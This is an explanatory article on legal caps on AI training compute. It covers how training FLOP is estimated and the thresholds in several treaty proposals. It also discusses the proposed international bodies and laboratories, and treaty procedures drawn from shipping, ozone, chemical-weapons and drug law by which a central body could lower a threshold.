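# Legal enforcement of AI training limits after an international body lowers a compute threshold

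## What a limit on AI training is and why it would be lowered

A limit on AI training is a legal rule that caps how much computation a developer may use to produce an AI model. Several researchers and campaign groups have proposed writing such a cap into a treaty and giving an international body the power to lower it later. No such body exists. The proposals focus on computation because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and outsiders can count chips and hours but not ideas. But developers get more capability out of the same computation every year, so any cap that is strict when states agree on it will be less strict two years later.

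### Counting the computation

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the text that follows a given piece of text. Training finds good values for these parameters. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer starts with random values and runs the model over trillions of tokens (fragments of text, on average a little shorter than a word). After every batch, each parameter is adjusted slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The next stage is post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely.

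Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares to the distance a car has travelled. The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips working together, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a cluster speed, above which a legal rule applies.

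Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the total. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out the correction. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6ND

Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate excludes post-training, which adds to the total. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of active parameters.

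An inspector who knows nothing about the model can come at the same quantity from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip rated at about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable working assumption. That leaves about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per H100-equivalent. Ten thousand such chips would finish the 70-billion-parameter example in about 18 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on a thousand chips.

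The assumed chip speed matters a good deal for a legal limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has drafted a treaty of this kind, calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That implies about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which is the full rated speed for training with 16-bit numbers, or half the rated speed with coarser 8-bit numbers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, the same 16 chips would need almost five years.

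### Prohibitions, licences and limits on clusters

Proposals differ in whether they prohibit training above a threshold (a strict threshold) or require a licence, approval or monitoring for it (a regulated threshold). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four give figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "pause button" for AI. MIRI's draft treaty is by Scher and colleagues (2025). *A Narrow Path* (2025) is a plan by Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is a book-length essay.

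| Threshold | Al Ramiah and colleagues | MIRI draft treaty | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, total training FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Strict, post-training FLOP | – | 10²³ | – | – |
| Strict, cluster speed (FLOP/s) | – | – | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Regulated, total training FLOP | – | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Regulated, post-training | – | – | licence for changes that raise capability, no FLOP figure | – |
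| Regulated, cluster speed (FLOP/s) | – | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |

The strict limits on total training compute span a factor of a thousand. MIRI deliberately chose the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than the compute used to train existing open models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and a training run that reached the limit would cost around a million dollars. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, including larger ones. MIRI does not claim to have derived the number. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligent system, and MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with the algorithms and data available when the treaty takes effect.

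An inspector can check a limit on cluster speed by counting the chips at an installation, whereas checking a limit on a project's total FLOP means keeping accounts over months and perhaps over several sites. Under *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit is the effective cap for a developer at a single site, and the total matters mainly for runs that spread over many sites. The plan's ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s allows a cluster of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would produce about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and would need nearly eight years to reach the plan's ceiling on total training compute. Aguirre's cluster ceiling is ten times higher, and a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days at the same utilisation.

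The compute thresholds already in law impose duties on developers but do not prohibit training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes that law, along with newer ones in New York and Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that meets these duties may train as large a model as it can pay for. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also required only reports, from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and from operators of clusters with fast internal networking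 that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second.

Because of this difference in purpose, a threshold meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to move down, while one meant to identify the few largest models should rise as those models grow. Ansari notes that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months while the EU threshold, which is of the second kind, has not changed. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

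### Why a fixed limit loosens

Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g every year. After t years, a cap of L FLOP permits models as capable as those that would have taken L × gᵗ FLOP at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the central body would have to lower the cap to L ÷ gᵗ FLOP.

MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that g is about 3, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. Even if g is 3, after two years a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow training that once took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To restore the cap's original effect, the central body would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and repeat a roughly tenfold cut every two years. If g were 10, a tenfold cut would be needed every year. MIRI expects a treaty to take one or two years to enter into force, so the cap would already have loosened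 somewhat before enforcement began.

It is hard to tell how fast g is moving now. The most discussed evidence of late 2026 concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published this loss, as log-perplexity, for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

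This does not establish a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress, because loss also falls when a developer spends more compute, and a plot of loss against release date cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous commenter gw, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute more or less at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is catch-up and need not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR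 researchers acknowledged in early December that two broader capability indices show no matching break. The researchers hypothesised that models differ in how well they turn longer outputs into better results.

Pretraining accounts for only part of a model's capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's April analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A cap that counted only pretraining compute would have missed most of these gains, which is one reason the rules on what compute counts matter so much.

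The most direct evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less. These included models that had pushed the frontier of capability. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure includes post-training, according to a follow-up by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). At the working speed used above, 50,000 H100s would take about two months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

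Comparing the disclosure with the table shows a weakness in the looser proposals. A strict limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have prohibited none of those models, and at most they would have needed a licence. Existing law only triggers duties, but McCandlish saw a similar problem there. He argued that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own can miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June Anthropic, one of the companies subject to that law, has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects the change to affect itself more than most of its competitors.

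How bad the news is for a treaty depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need. backslashN thought it seriously weakened any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, because clusters too small to be monitored might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to have used more. He guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods new in 2026 could reproduce it with about a third of that compute. If this one forum user's estimates are right, an agreement could still have prevented a repeat of that model, but only with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the 3 × 10²⁶ that would have sufficed a year earlier.

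A central body could try to slow the algorithmic progress that loosens a cap. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into better training algorithms, and inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only methods that predate the treaty. Without such a restriction, developers under a cap still have good reason to keep improving their methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a related idea, a ceiling on how good pretraining may get. They reason that companies would keep discovering improvements they could not use. Others could obtain these through theft or leaks, and if a company broke the ceiling, or the ceiling was relaxed, the company could very quickly reach the level it would have reached without one. Under a cap on FLOP, companies can use some of the improvements immediately, because a better algorithm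 produces a better model with the same compute. The other risks remain, and anyone who later exceeds the cap does so with the best methods available, gaining more from each extra FLOP than a violator would have gained when the treaty began.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

All this supports the argument that compute is the wrong thing to limit. The AI developer Cohere, which has a commercial interest in the matter, makes that argument in *The Limits of Thresholds*, drawing on a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker. Cohere argues that factors other than compute affect what a model can do, that factors other than capability affect how much risk it poses, and that FLOP is a flawed measure of compute. Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. MIRI says FLOP tracks capability only "roughly", and lists as open problems the effect of compute used after pretraining, including while the model is in use,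 and ambiguities in how to count operations.

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only once it exists, which may be too late if the model is dangerous enough. Training compute can be estimated from the plan for a run, before the run starts. Inspectors can also verify it from outside, since the chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power. A developer is unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident, but might well cross a capability threshold that way.

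Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has proposed as the basis for common limits among developers, does worse on this test. It reflects algorithmic progress, which a count of FLOP ignores. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs, but they can measure it only on a model they have already trained. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it also leaves out reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is also easier to distort. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite measured perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

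The timing argument is good, but it supports some uses of a threshold better than others. Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a simple first test that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and they want a mechanism for updating the number. Under this approach, a harmless model above the threshold faces only some paperwork and an evaluation. A strict threshold has no second test, so it stops harmless large runs along with dangerous ones. This is why MIRI's draft leaves room for exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Below the strict threshold, the rules for the regulated tier have to catch any risks that a compute measure misses. Lowering the number accounts for better algorithms, but it doesn't address compute used when a model is in use, or risks that depend on who is using it.

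Lowering the threshold also makes violations harder to detect. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000. Either run would take about a month, so a central body that cut its cap a hundredfold to keep up with better algorithms would have inspectors looking for clusters a hundredth of the size. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better hardware to fit a given amount of compute into ever smaller facilities, which would make detection harder still.

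## The international bodies that have been proposed

Someone must choose the lower limit, find the smaller clusters it now covers, and act against developers who carry on as before. The proposals assign these jobs differently, but most leave punishing companies to national governments, so the central body depends on states to carry out its decisions. Several also provide for an international laboratory that may train models forbidden to everyone else.

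### ControlAI's plan and GUARD

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024 and revised in 2025, proposes a plan with three phases. First, countries would pass national laws that ControlAI hopes would keep anyone from building a superintelligent system for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing those laws. Finally, scientists would develop ways to measure machine intelligence and to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

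GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, is a joint research laboratory in the plan's second phase, not an enforcement agency. The plan makes a separate International AI Safety Commission responsible for the thresholds and an International AI Tribunal responsible for disputes. GUARD may train models above the limit that applies to everyone else.

National regulators would do most of the enforcement. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a briefing for governments, proposes turning AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models, into independent regulators. The British and American governments opened the first of these institutes. The regulators would issue three kinds of licence under the plan's regulated thresholds: for training runs, for data centres and cloud providers with more than about 100 H100s, and for companies that build on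 a licensed model. A company would get the third kind automatically if its changes added no significant capability. *A Narrow Path* would let national regulators shut down training runs, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

Inside each national regulator, an AI Safety Board would define the thresholds, with advice from a group of scientists. That works while each country acts alone, but once an international commission sets the threshold, a treaty would have to bar national boards from choosing a higher one.

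ControlAI also wants national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", which would be difficult in a one-party state. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when the central government sent inspection teams. Chinese nuclear regulation is more encouraging. The regulators sit within Party-led ministries, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A treaty on AI training could probably work without independent regulators if outsiders could check their work.

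### Who would choose the number

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's draft treaty, which would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. They reason that these two countries lead frontier development and that governments can adapt an agreement faster when fewer of them have to consent. The council could later admit other states with power over AI development.

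If each member has one vote, a council of two can adopt nothing unless both agree, whether the rule is majority or unanimity. Either government could block a cut in the cap by doing nothing. The draft reduces this danger by allowing a technical body to change the thresholds, which matters a good deal if better algorithms make a cut necessary every year or two. Other countries that join would be accepting limits chosen by two governments and their experts. Scher and colleagues expect most states to sign anyway, partly because of American and Chinese influence and partly for security and access to AI infrastructure, and they expect some that hold out to face economic sanctions.

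In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre gives an example in which the US executive asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Meanwhile, the US government opens talks with other countries that host AI development, which lead to an international agency whose limits take legal force in the signatory states. The agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. A small permanent agency could act more quickly than a conference of governments, but governments would be giving it power over their own industries in advance.

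Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would rely mostly on existing institutions. It would place developers above a compute threshold under rigorous oversight by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would audit the models and the developers' information security and management, and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. The announcement *New AI safety treaty paper out* adds that the institutes are best placed to specify and revise the threshold. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

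The people who test models are a sensible choice to set the compute threshold, since they are likely to notice first when smaller training runs start to produce dangerous models. But the network would depend heavily on its national members. An institute may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, because those tests require deep access and security clearances. The other institutes would have to accept its results, so a decision to pause an American model would rest largely on American findings. When Scholefield and colleagues were writing, China had no official national institute, but five organisations performed similar functions between them.

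Two further designs divide the work among more bodies. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), suggests a council to make the main political decisions and a commission to give scientific advice. An agency would set standards and monitor how states apply them, a joint laboratory would do research, and an adjudication mechanism would settle disputes. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would put most of the world's frontier computing capacity in a few secure facilities, under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Its decision-making would at first follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's 1950s forerunner, whose High Authority could bind member governments by majority vote. This goes much further than a US–China council would, and it is hard to imagine either country accepting it for its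 most valuable computers.

### Who would inspect and punish

The proposed inspectors' powers differ widely, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of control measures, which doesn't address institutional questions. *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft both provide for on-site inspectors, and MIRI adds challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a site they suspect. Both also use satellites and power records to look for undeclared computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten list none of these measures for Aguirre's proposal, which relies on a register of chips, reports on how their owners use them, controls built into the hardware, and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. His agency would therefore know a great deal about registered chips but would need help from national intelligence services to find unregistered ones.

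Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will each suspect the other of hiding chips, so their draft agreement supports independent checks by each country alongside the shared ones. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips, and owners could keep clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities.

Each member state would have to ban and prevent forbidden development on its own territory. If a state failed to do so, or stayed outside the agreement and built what the agreement forbids, other states would respond, not the technical body. According to MIRI's *Summary*, those states could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved.

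Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, has the central body deal only with states. An International AI Organisation would certify that a country's rules meet international standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation would not need to fine companies or enter their premises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) similarly proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor domestic regimes, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. Both designs would suit governments that refuse to let an outside body command their companies, but a lowered threshold would bind a developer only once its own government acted.

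A treaty could also set the limit before inspectors are in place. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of AI above an agreed amount of computation and committing the parties to negotiate an enforcement agency. Such a treaty would be quicker to conclude, but until those negotiations succeeded, each state would have to check the others' compliance by its own means.

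| Design | Who sets the limit | Who acts against developers | Means of checking | Who may train above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | International AI Safety Commission | National regulators | On-site inspectors, satellites, chip register | GUARD |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, under a US–China council | Member states | On-site and challenge inspections, national intelligence | Nobody, apart from approved narrow uses |
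| Aguirre | International agency | Signatory states | Chip register, usage reports, hardware controls | Nobody, unless the agency raises the limit |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of AI safety institutes | The institutes, which can order a pause | Audits of models, security and management | Any developer that passes the audits |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Council, with scientific advice | National licensing to common standards | Monitoring by an agency | A joint laboratory, up to a second limit |

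### Whether the guardian may train above the limit

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a predecessor to GUARD. Miotti later led the writing of *A Narrow Path*. MAGIC would be the only organisation permitted to train models above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested figure. Signatory states would make cloud providers block larger runs by anyone else. The proposal compares this to CERN, the European physics laboratory, which has exclusive access to the Large Hadron Collider. The comparison fits the pooling of money and talent but not the monopoly, since CERN's members never agreed to bar anyone else from building a collider.

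David Wood, who supports *A Narrow Path* as a starting point, made the case for a single project on his blog dw2 in November 2024. He argues that a general pause may hold while only a few countries can train the most capable models, but as hardware and methods improve, more groups will be able to, and one of them will eventually break it. If someone is going to build a superintelligent system anyway, he thinks it should be a carefully chosen team watched by the world's leading safety researchers. A team without rivals would also have less reason to cut corners. A joint laboratory would give governments a share in the research and its results in return for the projects they give up.

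Scher and colleagues reject this for now. They think nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make highly capable AI share human values. If they are right, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company's data centre. Wood reaches the same conclusion. He argues that even a careful team under no pressure could lose control of what it had built, and that containment at a secure facility can fail.

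The exemption would also make the limit harder to enforce. MIRI's draft works by preventing training. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, the authorities must also control its use, which requires more invasive measures. An exempt laboratory might produce such a model. Anyone who stole the model's parameters would have the result of a forbidden training run without needing the chips for one. The laboratory's staff would also learn how to get more capability from each FLOP, and if their methods leaked, the central body would have to lower everyone else's cap sooner.

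Lowering the companies' threshold would also shift the balance of power toward the laboratory. Suppose companies may use 10²⁵ FLOP and the laboratory 10²⁷. If the central body cuts the companies' cap to 10²⁴, the laboratory's advantage in training compute grows from a hundredfold to a thousandfold. Whoever controls the laboratory has something to gain from every such cut, whether or not safety requires it. In a later post, *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Wood argues that people in control of near-human-level AI would put their own security first when the stakes rose, even if they had behaved well until then. He is writing about private owners of AI, but the same incentives would apply to officials in charge of the only laboratory of its kind.

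Supporters of a joint laboratory have three replies, one of which is to give the laboratory a ceiling too. Tolga Bilge, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, drafted a treaty in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may train above 10²³ FLOP and nobody may train above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would likewise let their proposed laboratory build systems too risky for companies, but would prohibit AI of extreme risk until adequate safety measures exist. Supporters who give this reply accept much of the objection, since they agree that some training is too dangerous for anyone. The laboratory's ceiling would also have to fall along with the companies' cap, because better algorithms produce more capable systems from the same amount of compute.

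Another response is to let outsiders stop the laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues put research and monitoring in separate bodies, so the people who want to train a larger model are not also the ones checking whether it is allowed. The multi-sovereign design goes further by letting states halt dangerous work at its own central organisation, through steps ranging from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, unilateral intervention. These safeguards address the abuse of power better than the technical danger. An off-switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and a right of unilateral intervention could start the kind of conflict the agreement is supposed to prevent.

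The most persuasive reply concerns timing. Wood would begin with a pause for everyone and keep open the option of a single global project if the science of predicting AI capabilities goes well. Scher and colleagues are closer to this than their rejection suggests, since they list a cautious, globally monitored AI development project among the conditions that might allow states to lift the restrictions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such a laboratory may exceed the limit before someone has shown how to do so safely, or only afterwards.

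Nobody can currently show that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as accepting that its evaluations cannot certify this, and researchers do not yet know how to make such tests comprehensive. If GUARD were exempt from the limit, it would have to rely on the same tests as a company. That is a good reason for the limit to apply to GUARD as well, at least at first. GUARD could still do safety research on models below the limit, and the commission could allow larger runs one at a time if the evidence improved.

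The exemptions in MIRI's draft depend on a model's purpose rather than who builds it, and the technical body would oversee them. Unlike having an international staff build the model, a narrow purpose is at least a reason to expect less danger. Inspectors would then have the difficult task of making sure that a large model built for self-driving cars had not learned to do much else.

### The position in late 2026

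Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that governments lacked the political will for their proposed agreement, and added a version that states could adopt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The Council of Europe concluded the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit training.

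Some newer proposals are less demanding. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) takes as given that states are investing heavily in their own computing infrastructure and models. It would apply the binding core of an international regime only to systems above a threshold that combines compute and capability. One of its reference points is the 2011 framework for banks so large that their failure would endanger the global financial system. Supervisors place heavier requirements on those banks but do not ban them, so the analogy fits a threshold that triggers regulation better than one that triggers a ban.

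The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation and nuclear safety, they started with narrow, practical measures and built on them. For AI, the article points to a shared list of the gravest risks, a compute threshold, testing before release and incident reporting. It finds parts of this emerging separately in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi. A common threshold for testing would give governments practice in counting training compute the same way, though it would not cap training. No central body could meaningfully lower a limit unless governments counted compute consistently.

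On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His appeal created no body and set no threshold, and diplomacy that month did not come close to establishing an institution with power over training.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but according to The Next Web they agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Scher and colleagues, Scholefield and colleagues, and Wood all consider both countries essential to any agreement to limit training.

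## How a decision to lower a threshold becomes binding on states

International law binds a state mainly to rules it has accepted. If the United States and China joined a treaty limiting AI training, a threshold decision (a formal act of the central body that changes a compute threshold) would therefore bind them only if the treaty contained a procedure for changing the threshold.

Suppose the treaty prohibits training above 10²⁶ FLOP and the central body wants to cut the limit to 10²⁵. A binding decision would apply to every member state without a second ratification, because each accepted the duty to comply when it joined the treaty. The body could instead recommend the lower limit, but governments may lawfully ignore a recommendation. If it published the limit as a technical standard, the standard would be compulsory only where a law, a contract or another treaty referred to it. If it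 proposed a treaty amendment, each state would have to ratify it, often with its legislature's approval, and any state that didn't would stay at 10²⁶.

Ratifying a lower threshold can easily take so long that the cut is no longer useful. In October 2016 the parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer met in Kigali and agreed to add a new group of chemicals, the hydrofluorocarbons. The amendment entered into force 26 months later, in January 2019, and only for states that had ratified it. China accepted it in 2021 and the United States in 2022. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, that compute would fall by a factor of about 11 in 26 months. If a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP took that long to enter into force, the new cap would by then allow more capable models than the old cap did when negotiators agreed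 to the cut.

### Changes that a state can refuse

In shipping law, a treaty change can take effect without ratification if too few states object. Governments negotiate changes to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (1973), known as MARPOL, at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. Under Article 16, the IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before the responsible committee considers it. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it. The committee then sets a deadline for objections at least ten months away. The change counts as accepted on that date unless a third of the parties, or parties whose merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage, have objected. It enters into force six months after acceptance.

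Lawyers call this tacit acceptance, and it is routine. In October 2016, the IMO's environment committee adopted rules on collecting data about ships' fuel consumption, and the IMO set 1 September 2017 as the date on which states' silence would count as consent. For an earlier change, the treaty record *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* gives a deadline of 1 February 2005. No state objected, and the new rules applied from 1 August.

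The procedure covers MARPOL's annexes and appendices, which contain the technical rules. A change to the articles needs express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, whose fleets must together make up at least half the world's shipping tonnage. Anyone drafting an AI treaty on this model would therefore put the FLOP threshold in an appendix.

The cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take at least 22 months to become binding: six for circulation, ten for objections and six before entry into force. A party could still opt out by declaring in time that it did not accept the change. Under MARPOL, such a party counts as a non-party for that amendment only, so a country with large data centres could keep its other rights under the treaty and go on training at 10²⁶. If drafters replaced shipping tonnage with a share of the world's AI chips, the United States, which probably hosts more than half of them,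 could block the cut for everyone.

The 1971 UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances has a narrower opt-out. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a drug, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, can then place it under control if two-thirds of its members vote to do so. The decision takes effect 180 days after the UN communicates it. During that time a party may give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, but it must still apply a minimum set, such as licences for manufacturers. An AI treaty could include a similar rule, under which a state that rejected the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would still have to license and monitor every run between the new limit and the old one.

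### Changes that bind a dissenter

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for tightening controls on chemicals already on its lists. Under Article 2(9), the protocol's secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, if that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It enters into force six months after the UN, as the treaty's depositary, circulates it, unless the parties choose another date.

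The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used this procedure to tighten limits, roughly as a central body would want to do with a compute threshold. The 1987 text required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 changed the requirement to zero consumption from January 1996. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties. They took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The United Nations' notice *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) records that a later set, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect on 5 August 1996. Two of those eight months passed before the UN sent out the notice.

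Two decisions from one meeting in September 1997 show how much time the shortcut saves. The first made adjustments that would bind every party six months after the United Nations gave notice of them, and they were in force by June 1998. The second was an amendment that introduced licences for trade in the chemicals. It needed ratification, so it did not take effect until November 1999, and it bound only the states that had ratified it.

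On this model, the cut to 10²⁵ FLOP would bind states 12 to 14 months after someone proposed it. But the precedent is weaker than the treaty's text suggests. The parties appear to have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, so no large producer has yet had to decide whether to obey a cut it voted against.

Changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals also bind every party, but any party can force a debate first. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change. If it recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the full Conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after parties are notified. Under the same procedure, an uncontested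 cut in a compute threshold would take about a year to become binding.

A contested change would take longer than an uncontested one. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok-type nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals, after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The Executive Council backed the proposal in January 2019, but the Conference also had to approve it, and did so that November, along with a Russian proposal. The new controls took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal.

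The UN's older drug treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, needs less agreement. After a WHO recommendation, a simple majority of the voting members of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change the controls on a drug, and the decision takes effect for each party when that party receives the notice. In December 2020 the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the convention's strictest schedule. The same procedure can tighten controls. The expert assessment takes up most of the time between proposal and decision. WHO's committee usually meets in the autumn and the Commission votes the following spring, so lowering a compute threshold through a similar process would probably take six months to a year.

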